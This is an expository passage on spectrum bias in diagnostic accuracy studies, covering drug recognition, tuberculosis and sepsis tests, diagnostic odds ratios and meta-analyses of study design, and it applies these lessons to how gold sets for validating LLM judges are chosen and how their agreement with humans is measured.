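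In a 1985 laboratory study, Bigelow gave volunteers known doses of various drugs or a placebo and had officers examine them. Kane reports that for every drug given at more than one dose, the officers were less accurate at the lower dose. The study highlighted results from doses three and six times the usual prescription level. In its best-known result, officers named the right class of drug for 91.7% of the people they judged intoxicated.

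The dose experiment is useful because the researchers set the difficulty themselves instead of inferring it from the officers' mistakes. But the answer key counted anyone who had received any dose as impaired. Some people on a low dose may not have been impaired, and an officer who called them sober would have been right. Part of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from wrong labels rather than harder cases. The size of the drop is also unclear because Kane doesn't give the officers' accuracy at each dose.

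Other features of the study made the task easier than it is in police work. The volunteers were healthy young men who had passed a standard sobriety test while sober, and the officers knew in advance which classes of drug were possible.

A 1986 field study by Compton used real suspects who had already been screened. Ordinary officers had arrested all 173 drivers on suspicion of drug use, and a brief examination had then removed anyone who did not seem impaired. The experts judged that every remaining driver had taken drugs, and 94% of them did have drugs in their blood. Anyone who answered "drugs" every time would also have been right 94% of the time, so the result gives no evidence that the experts could tell impaired drivers from sober ones.

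### When selection and detection depend on the same feature

A narrow range of patients does not always distort a test's accuracy. Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025), in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, argue that the size of the distortion depends on how far the patients selected for a study overlap with the patients the test can detect. Among people with the disease,

sensitivity in the selected group = share both selected and detected / share selected

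If selection has nothing to do with what the test detects, this equals the test's sensitivity among everyone with the disease.

Kendall and colleagues give figures from surveys of the general population. Of the people with tuberculosis confirmed by culture (growing the bacteria from a sample), 42% reported symptoms, 41% had bacteria visible under a microscope, and 22% had both. If the two were unrelated, about 17% would have had both. Microscopy therefore detected 52% of cases with symptoms (22 of every 42) but only 33% of cases without (19 of every 58). A study of only people with symptoms would overstate microscopy's sensitivity in the whole population by 11 percentage points.

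The distortion can be much larger. Kendall and colleagues modelled a cheap tongue-swab test that detects tuberculosis only when there are plenty of bacteria in the airways. They estimated its sensitivity in three groups:

| People tested | Sensitivity against culture |
|---|---|
| General population | 33% |
| People with a cough | 55% |
| People seeking care for symptoms | 68% |

The test is hypothetical, although its figures draw on real accuracy studies and a population survey. It needs the same amount of bacteria for a positive result in all three groups. Sensitivity rises because people with a cough tend to have more bacteria, and people ill enough to seek care have even more.

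The reference test can also narrow the range of cases. In people seeking care, the swab's estimated sensitivity was 68% against culture but 80% against Xpert, a molecular test of sputum. Xpert misses some cases with few bacteria, which the swab would also miss, so those cases are not counted when Xpert is the reference.

Spectrum bias can also affect tests that measure something other than bacteria, though to different degrees. C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, detected 91% of tuberculosis cases with a high bacterial load and 47% of those with a low one. An AI system that reads chest x-rays detected 96% of the high-load cases and 82% of the low-load ones. A study that mostly enrolled people with high bacterial loads would exaggerate the blood marker's sensitivity far more than the x-ray system's.

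Specificity may move in the opposite direction from sensitivity. A newer version of Xpert gives more false positives in people seeking care than in the general population, possibly because past tuberculosis can leave both respiratory symptoms and traces of bacterial DNA. Figures from a clinic would then overstate the test's sensitivity in the community but understate its specificity. The smear tests described earlier followed the same pattern. Feinstein's imaginary study, by contrast, overstated both sensitivity and specificity because its comparison group was healthy staff rather than patients with other illnesses.

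Newman and Kohn show that a higher rate of disease does not always mean more severe disease. Iron deficiency is more common in Tanzania than in the United States and probably more severe, so signs such as pallor should detect a larger share of cases there. For prostate cancer, however, widespread blood testing raises the number of known cases by finding small tumours, many of which a doctor's physical examination will miss. Knowing only how common a disease is therefore isn't enough to predict whether sensitivity will rise or fall.

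Selecting items for a gold set therefore does harm only when the reason for selecting them is related to which items are easy for the evaluator. A gold set containing wrong proofs whose errors people noticed quickly will probably favour an evaluator that relies on the same obvious signs. Picking proofs at random from those the evaluator will later grade should avoid this.

### Spectrum effect or spectrum bias

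Researchers disagree about what to call these differences. Lachs and colleagues use "spectrum bias" to mean that a test's sensitivity or specificity varies between different kinds of patients. Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, object that this variation is not a bias if researchers analyse it properly. They prefer "spectrum effect" and recommend reporting accuracy separately for each group, as far as the number of patients allows. Feinstein had similarly proposed one set of figures for people being screened and another for people whose doctors already suspected the disease.

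Usher-Smith and colleagues share that preference and point out that Ransohoff and Feinstein never used the phrase "spectrum bias". On this view, the dipstick's 92% and 56% are both correct, and the bias would be in applying the 92% to patients with few symptoms.

The disagreement is partly about what people expect of a test. Textbooks often define sensitivity and specificity as if they were the same for all patients. *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (2025) argues that this is an assumption. The assumption requires the test result to be independent of every characteristic of the patient except whether they have the disease.

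Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the consequences with an invented example. A family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection, which affects about 10% of his patients with coughs and colds. One study compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. Another tested a cross-section of the general population and reported 72% and 92%. A patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of being infected according to the first study's figures but a 50% chance according to the second's, which could change the doctor's decision to prescribe antibiotics.

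The calculation uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how much a test result should change the odds of disease:

- For a positive result, the ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity).
- For a negative result, it is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In the second study, the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 0.72 / 0.08 = 9. The odds before the test are 1 to 9, so after a positive result they are even.

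In their analysis of cervical smears, Elie and Coste use likelihood ratios to distinguish spectrum effect from spectrum bias. They say a characteristic such as age causes a spectrum effect if it changes a test's sensitivity or specificity. It causes a spectrum bias if it also changes the likelihood ratios, because a doctor using the overall figures would then misjudge a patient's chance of disease.

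To tell the two apart, they fit two kinds of regression model. The first predicts the test result from disease status and patient characteristics, which shows how sensitivity and specificity vary. The second predicts disease, once without the test result and once with it. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the difference between the two predictions:

log(likelihood ratio) = log(odds of disease after the test) − log(odds of disease before the test)

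Including several characteristics in one model helps show which ones independently affect a test's accuracy. For example, smoking and education seemed to affect the smear's accuracy until the researchers accounted for age, where the woman was tested, and whether she had human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer.

The likelihood ratios differed greatly between screening and referral clinics. When readers knew the patients' histories, the ratio for a positive smear was 12.3 in screening and 2.3 in the clinics. About 5% of the women in screening had disease, so a positive smear there meant a 41% chance of disease. Using the clinics' ratio for these women would give a chance of only 12%. For a negative smear, it would give 0.7% when the chance was really 1.8%.

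Age, by contrast, affected accuracy in these readings but had no detectable effect on the likelihood ratios once the researchers adjusted for the other characteristics. In their terms, this was a spectrum effect without spectrum bias.

That category is less distinct than it seems, because the two likelihood ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity. If sensitivity or specificity changes, at least one of the ratios must change too. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% in one group, and 90% and 85% in another. A positive result has a ratio of 6 in both groups, but the ratio for a negative result falls from 0.44 to 0.12, so a negative result is much more reassuring in the second group. When a study finds an effect without a bias, the change in the ratios may have been too small to detect.

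When readers did not have the patients' histories, the setting no longer had a detectable effect on the likelihood ratios after adjustment for HPV and age. Elie and Coste attribute the setting's earlier effect to the readers' knowledge of the histories. But the unadjusted ratios for a positive smear were still 9.0 in screening and 3.9 in the clinics, so someone who knew only where a woman had her smear would need a separate figure for each setting.

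## Comparisons across many studies of diagnostic accuracy

The dipstick, smear and tuberculosis examples show that the choice of patients can change a test's measured accuracy, but not how large the change usually is. To estimate the usual size, researchers collect meta-analyses, each of which pools studies of one test for one disease, and record how each study recruited its patients and confirmed their diagnoses. Within each meta-analysis, they compare studies that have a particular design feature with studies that lack it. They then average the differences across the meta-analyses.

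### The diagnostic odds ratio

These comparisons require a single measure of accuracy for each study, usually the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the same odds among people without it.

Agha, Yasin and AlShamsi (2025), in *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification*, tested whether a score calculated from a routine blood count could detect sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. They compared intensive-care patients who had sepsis with outpatients who had no sign of infection, and reported a sensitivity of 88.5% and a specificity of 91.3%.

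| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 46 | 9 |
| Negative result | 6 | 95 |

The diagnostic odds ratio is (46 / 6) / (9 / 95), or about 81. A test that does no better than guessing has a ratio of 1. Dividing the likelihood ratio for a positive result by the one for a negative result gives the same figure.

Suzuki's *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (2006) recommends odds ratios for comparing tests because they do not depend on how common the disease is. If Agha and colleagues had recruited twice as many outpatients and found the same specificity, their odds ratio would still be 81.

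Predictive values depend on how common the disease is among the people studied, which matters when researchers recruit people with and without the disease separately (a case-control design). *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) describes a study of 63 patients with an abscess near the spinal cord and 126 other patients with spine pain. Five patients with an abscess and one without had the three classic signs of an abscess, so the study reported a positive predictive value of 83% (5 of 6). But a third of the patients had an abscess only because the researchers recruited them in that proportion. If 1 in 100 people with spine pain had an abscess, and the signs were as frequent in each group as in the study, the positive predictive value would be about 9%.

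To measure the effect of a design feature, researchers divide the average diagnostic odds ratio of the studies that have it by the average for those that don't. The result is the relative diagnostic odds ratio. A value of 3 does not mean that a test gives three times as many correct results. For a test whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, relative odds ratios translate into percentages as follows:

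| Sensitivity and specificity without the feature | Relative odds ratio 1.5 | 3 | 4.9 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 72% | 77% | 85% |
| 80% | 83% | 87% | 90% | 94% |
| 95% | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% |

### Severe cases and healthy controls

In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues compared 184 studies that evaluated 218 tests. Studies that recruited diseased patients and a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). At that ratio, a test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% would appear to have about 87% for both.

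Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the analysis with 487 studies from 31 other meta-analyses. They also separated two kinds of case-control study that Lijmer's figure combines: those that compare severe cases with healthy people, and those that also recruit the two groups separately but avoid these extremes.

For a single design feature, their model is

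log(diagnostic odds ratio) = α + βS + (γ + υ)X + error

Here α is the test's accuracy, and X is 1 if the study has the feature and 0 otherwise. S adjusts for each study's cut-off, because a lower cut-off raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The average effect of the feature is γ, and e^γ is the relative odds ratio. The term υ lets the effect vary between meta-analyses. Lijmer and colleagues had assumed the same effect in every meta-analysis, which made their intervals narrower. The full model includes 13 features at once, so the estimate for each adjusts for the others.

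| Design feature | Studies with it | Relative odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 5 | 4.9 | 0.6–37.3 |
| Other case-control designs | 37 | 1.1 | 0.4–3.4 |
| Hard-to-diagnose patients left out | 85 | 0.9 | 0.6–1.3 |
| Hard-to-diagnose patients favoured | 43 | 1.0 | 0.6–1.7 |
| Patients not enrolled consecutively | 173 | 1.5 | 1.0–2.1 |
| Data collected retrospectively | 106 | 1.6 | 1.1–2.2 |
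| Patients chosen because doctors had referred them for the test | 36 | 0.5 | 0.3–0.9 |

The largest estimate of bias is for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, as expected from Ransohoff and Feinstein's 1978 argument. This estimate is also the least certain, because only five studies in two meta-analyses used this design, and the results of the two meta-analyses differed. The overestimate of accuracy was very large for a blood test for certain bacterial infections and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

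The estimate for other case-control designs is close to 1, which suggests that recruiting the groups separately may do little harm if researchers avoid the extremes. However, the two intervals overlap too much to establish a difference between the designs. For gold sets, the closest equivalent to the extreme design is a collection of plainly correct and plainly wrong answers.

Other evidence on case-control designs is mixed. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that case-control designs and disease severity affect measured accuracy. These effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity. But a larger analysis of 705 studies from 49 meta-analyses found no statistically significant effect of case-control designs, and the effect varied substantially between meta-analyses.

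### Leaving out difficult patients

Rutjes and colleagues looked for studies that used extra criteria to exclude patients whose characteristics might cause a false positive or false negative. Excluding these hard-to-diagnose patients should raise measured accuracy, but the relative odds ratio was 0.9. Even at the upper end of the confidence interval, 1.3, a sensitivity and specificity of 80% would rise only to about 82%.

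This counts against a large average effect, at least from reported exclusions. Studies that excluded difficult patients without reporting it would have ended up in the comparison group, hiding some of the effect. Rutjes and colleagues say that poor reporting kept them from adequately examining selection criteria and the range of patients. An exclusion criterion may also remove very few people, or people whom the test would have classified correctly.

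The result for non-consecutive enrolment fits the expected pattern better. Researchers who enrol every eligible patient in turn cannot pick the convenient ones. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, give the example of emergency doctors using ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. A study of consecutive patients found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%, while studies of non-consecutive patients reported 100% sensitivity and a specificity of 92% to 100%. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that the non-consecutive studies may have left out complex cases, patients who were difficult to scan, or unclear results.

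Discarding unclear test results differs from excluding difficult patients because the test's own results determine which cases are dropped. In the lung-scan study, discarding them raised both sensitivity and specificity. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of CT scans of the coronary arteries in which counting every unreadable scan as an error gave an area under the curve of 0.93, while other ways of handling these scans gave 0.96 to 0.99. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Consensus filtering also removes unclear cases, but it relies on disagreement among annotators instead of the evaluator's own uncertainty.

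### Ruptured breast implants

A much larger difference appeared in a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for detecting ruptured silicone breast implants. According to Pavlou and colleagues, accuracy in studies of patients with symptoms was 14 times higher than in studies of patients without symptoms, and twice as high as in studies that included both.

The figure of 14 is almost certainly a relative diagnostic odds ratio. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so a 14-fold ratio of sensitivities would require MRI to have detected 7% or fewer of the ruptures in patients without symptoms. A relative diagnostic odds ratio of 14 could mean that sensitivity and specificity both rise from 60% to 85%, or from 80% to 94%. Either difference is large, but much smaller than "14 times higher" suggests.

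### When the selected cases are harder

Selection can also make a test look worse than it is. In Rutjes and colleagues' analysis, studies that chose patients because their doctors had referred them for the test had half the diagnostic odds ratio of studies that chose patients by their symptoms. If a test's sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, a study with that bias would report about 74% for both. They suggest that doctors may treat the most obvious cases without the test and never order it for people who probably don't have the disease, which would leave the patients who are hardest to classify.

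Whether 74% underestimates the test's accuracy depends on which patients will be tested. If doctors will keep referring only uncertain patients, 74% is the right figure. It would be too low for a programme that tests everyone with the relevant symptoms. Similarly, if people send an evaluator only the answers they cannot judge themselves, its accuracy on those answers is the right figure for that use but too low an estimate of its accuracy on all answers.

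Non-consecutive enrolment can also lower measured accuracy. If the reference test is expensive or invasive, researchers may not give it to patients whose diagnosis already seems clear, which removes easy cases from the study. Rutjes and colleagues think these opposing effects may explain why other analyses found no average effect of non-consecutive enrolment, or even lower accuracy.

Test sets for radiologists are often enriched with difficult images or with cancers, which are rare in routine screening. Difficult images should make a radiologist's score lower than their accuracy in practice. Extra cancers would not change sensitivity or specificity by themselves, but readers who expect many cancers may report them more readily. Rutjes and colleagues' closest category, 43 studies that favoured patients likely to produce false results, shows no average effect. But those studies cover many kinds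 of test, and the interval of 0.6 to 1.7 does not rule out a moderate effect.

The conditions of a reading test can matter as much as the cases. In *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, Newman and Kohn discuss a contest in which pathologists and computer programs looked for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The researchers asked eleven pathologists to examine 129 slides in about two hours, a pace meant to resemble clinical work. Their average area under the curve was 0.81, and the best reached 0.88. Another pathologist, who spent 30 hours on the same slides, reached 0.97. This is only one person's result, but it suggests that an unhurried test could overstate accuracy in a busy clinic even if the slides were typical.

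The best program scored 0.99. Newman and Kohn point out that unusually hard slides would invalidate the comparison with the pathologists only if those slides were unrealistically hard for people but easy for programs. The unhurried pathologist's result makes that unlikely.

### What the comparisons cannot show

Researchers who compare severe cases with healthy people may also be studying a newer test, or analysing their data differently, than researchers who enrol consecutive patients, because study designs are not assigned at random. A regression can adjust for these differences only if the published papers report them.

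In individual meta-analyses, other differences between studies can hide or reverse the expected pattern. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* covers AI systems that detect the death of bone tissue in the hip. The pooled diagnostic odds ratio was 111 in eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in four studies whose controls had other diseases. Sensitivity was 89% in the studies with healthy controls and 95% in the others. Healthy controls should not make a test worse at detecting disease, so the studies probably differed in other ways, such as the AI systems used or the severity of the patients' disease.

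Finding no difference can be equally hard to interpret. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* reports that dropping four studies with separate control groups did not materially change the results. But the five remaining studies gave a diagnostic odds ratio of 280 with an interval of 69 to 1,130, so a several-fold change could have gone unnoticed.

The diagnostic odds ratio can also stay the same when a distortion moves sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. Suppose a test correctly classifies 80 of 100 people with a disease and 80 of 100 without it. Its diagnostic odds ratio is 16. If researchers confirm the diagnosis of everyone who tests positive but only half of those who test negative, they will count 10 missed cases instead of 20, and 40 correct negatives instead of 80. Sensitivity rises to 89% and specificity falls to 67%, but the diagnostic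 odds ratio is still 16.

Kohn and colleagues give an extreme example of this kind of selection. A study of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis included only children who had had their appendix removed. The pain had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 5%, mainly because surgeons rarely operated on children without it. Selection could distort an evaluator's measured accuracy in the same way if people checked all the answers it accepted but only some of those it rejected.

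### Correcting a single study with an average

Agha and colleagues recognised that their comparison of intensive-care patients with outpatients would flatter their blood score. They therefore adjusted its accuracy to what they would expect among emergency patients with a suspected infection:

| | Reported | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.941 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Sensitivity | 88.5% | 58–74% |
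| Specificity | 91.3% | 66–81% |

The adjustment would change how doctors could use the score. If 5% of emergency patients had sepsis, a patient with a positive result would have a 35% chance of sepsis based on the reported figures, but only a 9% to 15% chance based on the adjusted ones.

To get the adjusted figures, they subtracted 0.15 to 0.25 from the area under the curve, 15 to 30 points from sensitivity and 10 to 25 points from specificity. They attribute these ranges to reviews of diagnostic studies but cite a paper on sample sizes for prediction models. The ranges are also large. The adjusted sensitivities and specificities imply that the design inflated the diagnostic odds ratio by a factor of about 7 to 29, compared with averages of 3.0 in Lijmer's analysis and 4.9 in Rutjes's.

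Results for another blood test for sepsis suggest that the adjustment may be too large. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* found an area under the curve of 0.90 in six trials that included healthy controls and 0.85 in four that did not. That 0.05 gap is well below the 0.15 to 0.25 that Agha and colleagues assumed. But the trials with healthy controls also included patients who had inflammation without infection, so their control groups were less extreme than one made up of outpatients alone.

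Using the published averages would not solve the problem. The blood score's diagnostic odds ratio of 81 is equivalent to a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each. Dividing that ratio by Rutjes and colleagues' estimate of 4.9 lowers both to about 80%. Dividing it by the ends of their interval, 0.6 and 37.3, gives 92% and 60%.

A more precise average would help only partly, because the effect differs between tests. Rutjes and colleagues estimated the variance of the case-control effect between meta-analyses at 0.7 on the logarithmic scale. Taken at face value, this means the effect for a particular test could be five times larger or smaller than the average. A doctor who wants to use the blood score needs to know the effect in one particular study, which an average across the published literature doesn't show.

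The sepsis study contains more direct evidence. A score above 0.485 counted as positive. The 38 patients with septic shock, the most severe form, had an average score of 0.621, but the 15 with sepsis and no shock averaged 0.398. So even among intensive-care patients, the average score for milder cases was below the cut-off. Fifteen patients are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result concerns this test and this disease. Agha and colleagues plan to enrol about 1,000 consecutive emergency patients with suspected infections, which would let them measure the accuracy that their adjustment estimates.

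### What QUADAS-2 and STARD ask

Two sets of guidelines address these problems. Systematic reviewers use QUADAS-2 to judge the studies they include, and STARD lists what researchers should report about their own studies.

The first question on the original QUADAS checklist, from 2003, was whether the patients in a study were representative of those who would receive the test in practice. Other questions covered whether the researchers had clearly described their selection criteria and reported unclear results. In *Updating QUADAS*, Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues explain that reviewers had trouble scoring the question about representative patients, and propose judging the risk of bias in a study's results separately from whether those results apply to the patients the review is about. The original checklist had combined these two judgements.

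QUADAS-2 covers four areas, including patient selection. Pavlou and colleagues' guide to the tool advises checking whether researchers enrolled consecutive patients, whether they recruited people with and without the disease separately, and whether the patients covered the full range seen in practice. Whiting and colleagues decided against an overall quality score, so reviewers can use the tool to identify reasons to doubt a study's results but not to correct them.

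Under the STARD guidelines, researchers should report their methods fully, including how they selected patients, so that readers can compare those patients with their own. Better reporting would also help analyses like that of Rutjes and colleagues, who found that only one of 487 studies met all 13 of their design standards. The quality of published studies may have improved since. Li, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Methodological bias and variation of systematic reviews on diagnostic test accuracy*, rated the quality of 550 studies from reviews published between 2008 and 2012 as good, although they may have used less demanding criteria.

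A study can follow the STARD reporting guideline and still have an unrepresentative sample. Agha and colleagues included the patient flow diagram that STARD recommends, and it shows intensive-care patients on one side and outpatients on the other.

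## How gold items are chosen in practice

A patient flow diagram shows whom a medical study left out. For gold sets, readers can find similar evidence in method descriptions, patents and paper appendices, which explain how people choose gold items and sometimes how many they discard. These details give some idea of whether gold items are easier than target cases.

### Test questions on crowdsourcing platforms

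Requesters on crowdsourcing platforms have good reasons to prefer clear gold items. A worker who fails gold items may lose pay or access to the task, so an item with a debatable answer would penalise careful workers. Requesters also need to know the answer in advance, which is easiest when it is obvious. Hard items with definite answers would also work, but they take more effort to find and verify.

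Oleson and colleagues (2011), at the crowdsourcing company CrowdFlower, proposed generating gold items with a program that alters items with known answers to contain a particular kind of mistake. If the task is to check business listings, for example, the program could replace a shop's web address with another firm's. The difficulty depends on the alteration. Most workers would notice the address of a firm in a different trade, but fewer would notice the address of another branch of the same chain. A set made this way covers only the mistakes that somebody thought to program.

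Requesters can also turn ordinary items into gold ones. In a March 2012 patent application assigned to Google, Dai and Brydon claim a method for identifying gold units that begins by collecting several responses to a unit of work. These items come from the real task, so their subject and format match it. Their difficulty depends on how requesters choose them. Choosing at random would keep the task's mix of cases, while preferring items on which workers agree would favour easy ones.

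A platform's routine records can't show whether its gold items are easier than its ordinary items, because ordinary items have no answer key from which to calculate workers' error rates. To find out, researchers would have to establish the right answers for a random sample of ordinary items and then compare the same workers' error rates on both kinds.

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar preference for clear items in finance, drawing on experience of validating AI systems for financial institutions. The researchers argue that benchmarks turn financial work into fixed questions with reference answers and simplified rules for accepting a response. Systems in use also have to deal with ambiguous requests, incomplete evidence and changing product definitions. The researchers want institutions to build their own test sets, but acknowledge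 that past cases may be few, annotation is expensive and acceptable behaviour may be unclear. Cases where acceptable behaviour is unclear are difficult to include in any gold set, because nobody can write down the right answer. This argument gives a reason to expect gold items to be clearer than real cases, but the paper provides no measurements to support it.

### Agreement corrected for chance

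To validate an LLM judge, researchers usually ask people to label some of the same cases and report how often the judge agrees with them. Two raters can agree often by chance if one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree. The correction, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts in the same proportions but without regard to the case. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

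Suppose a judge and a person each accept 90% of answers and give the same verdict on 90% of all answers. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each accepted half the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 to show that kappa can be much lower than raw agreement when one category dominates. However, 80% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.60 even with two equally common categories, so a gap of that size needn't mean that one category dominates.

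Neither kappa nor balanced accuracy adjusts for how easy the items are. If every item in a gold set is obvious, two competent raters will agree on all of them and kappa will be 1, as long as both verdicts occur.

### Three recent validations of LLM judges

Papers that use an LLM judge to take measurements often describe its validation in a paragraph or an appendix. Three examples from 2025 and 2026 illustrate this, though they are not a representative sample.

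*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) studied whether language models recognise mathematics problems that have no solution. A judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, read the models' reasoning and decided whether each had treated the problem as solvable. Two of the researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen pieces of reasoning to check the judge's decisions.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, used GPT-5 to judge answers to three types of question: those with one right answer, those with several, and ambiguous ones where the right response was to ask what the question meant. One person labelled 50 answers from each model for each question type.

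*FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to score long answers to questions about company reports. Two annotators with finance backgrounds scored 50 randomly selected answers by the same criteria.

| Material | What the judge had to decide | Correct answer shown? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on mathematics problems | Whether the model treated the problem as solvable | No | Kappa 0.94 |
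| Questions with one answer | Whether the model gave that answer | Yes | 98.0% agreement |
| Questions with several answers | Whether everything the model offered was on the list | Yes | 99.3% agreement |
| Ambiguous questions | Whether the model committed itself to an answer | No | 100% agreement |
| Financial questions | How accurate the answer was | Yes | Correlation 0.81 |
| Financial questions | How well the reports supported its claims | Yes | Correlation 0.63 |

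These samples came from the material that the judges were going to grade. A random sample of target cases avoids the error that arises when gold items are easier than the target cases, but it still has sampling error. Goloburda and colleagues tested five models, which would make 250 answers per question type. However, 99.3% agreement is impossible with 250 answers, though it fits 149 out of 150. With 150 answers, 98.0% agreement has a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 99%.

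The protection lasts only while the judge grades the same kind of material. If researchers later use the judge on a stronger model, whose wrong answers may be subtler, the old gold set will have a different mix of cases from the answers the judge now grades.

Like the 200-item gold set discussed earlier, a small random sample may have too few hard cases to measure the judge's accuracy on them. If 5% of the target cases are hard, about one in 13 random samples of 50 cases will have none.

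Xiros and colleagues' kappa of 0.94 would mean three disagreements in 100 if the two labels were equally common. The difficult cases for their judge are probably those in which a model changes its answer about whether the problem has a solution. The paper describes the label as the model's dominant behaviour throughout its reasoning, but the judge's instructions are to identify the model's final position, which may differ in these cases. A judge that was always right on 94 straightforward cases and guessed on six difficult ones would also make three errors on average.

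### Judges with an easier question to answer

The high figures in the table also depend on what the judges had to decide. Goloburda and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct answer for two of the three question types, so it mostly had to compare answers, as the graders did in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment. For the third type, it only had to check whether the model had asked for clarification. Xiros and colleagues told their judge to ignore whether the reasoning was correct and whether the problem had a solution.

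This doesn't make the validations unfair, because the judges had the same instructions and correct answers in their real work. But citing the 98.0% as GPT-5's accuracy at grading factual answers without a reference answer would be an error similar to spectrum bias, except that the task changes rather than the cases.

The lowest figure in the table fits this explanation. A correct answer helps a judge check whether a financial answer is accurate, but it is less help in checking whether the company reports support every claim, because the judge has to read the reports for that. The evidence is weak, however, because with 50 answers the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.63 is roughly 0.43 to 0.77. The human scores may also have been less consistent on this criterion, which would lower the correlation even if the judge did well.

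Correlation is also a limited measure of accuracy, because a judge that gave every answer exactly one point too many would still correlate perfectly with the human scores. Long and colleagues therefore showed that GPT-4o ranked answers in much the same order as the annotators, but not that it was equally strict.

### Reviews of judges in healthcare

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies. Thirteen had no human validators, and the other 36 had a median of three. Some had many more, including the benchmarks HealthBench, with 262 physicians, and MedHELM, with 49 clinicians. These counts don't show how many cases the researchers checked, since one clinician may label hundreds, or how hard the cases were.

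The larger review, by Li, Li and colleagues, covers 134 studies. For each one, they recorded the measures of performance, the results, the size of the validation sample and whether experts had checked the judge. They found a wide range of results:

| Measure of agreement with experts | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 66–96% | 83% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
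| Correlation of scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

Judges tended to agree with experts more on well-defined tasks. They agreed 89% of the time when checking 13,290 separate statements in summaries of hospital stays, but 73% of the time when assessing mental-health counselling. The smaller review found a similar pattern, with agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning.

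The judges weren't necessarily less accurate on harder work, because the experts also disagreed more with one another. In MedHELM, agreement on scores was 0.47 between the judges and clinicians and 0.43 among the clinicians. The cases may have been ambiguous as well as difficult. Either way, a result from a documentation task is a poor guide to how closely a judge will match experts on diagnostic reasoning.

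The choice of answer key can change the result as much as the choice of cases. In one study that Li, Li and colleagues describe, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. The first measure counts a verdict as correct if any expert shares it, so it is most lenient on cases where the experts disagree.

Another study in their review comes closer to measuring the effect of harder items. Claude Opus 4.6 checked whether medical concepts were valid, and its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts but 0.24 on concepts the researchers had deliberately altered. A gold set of unaltered concepts would not have revealed this low agreement. However, part of the fall could come from a change in the proportions of the verdicts, which also affect kappa.

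Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend testing judges on cases with known errors that range from minor to life-threatening. None of their 49 studies had tested whether a judge could distinguish minor errors from life-threatening ones. They also suggest testing judges on plausible but subtle errors, such as a slightly wrong dose or a borderline laboratory result, and on rare diseases and unusual symptoms.

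An error's severity is different from how difficult it is to detect. A tenfold overdose is dangerous but may be easy to spot, while a spelling mistake in a drug's name may be harmless and easy to miss. A useful set of known errors would therefore vary both. It would allow specificity (the share of wrong answers rejected) to be measured separately for each kind of error. But like gold items made by program, it would cover only the errors its designers thought of.

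Judges can't detect some dangerous errors without the patient's records, such as a recommendation that is sound for most people but harmful to someone who takes a particular medicine. None of the 49 studies examined whether judges had this information or used it properly. Li, Akhtar and colleagues point out that judging a clinical text in isolation is easier than judging whether it is right for the patient.

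### From selection rules to the size of the gap

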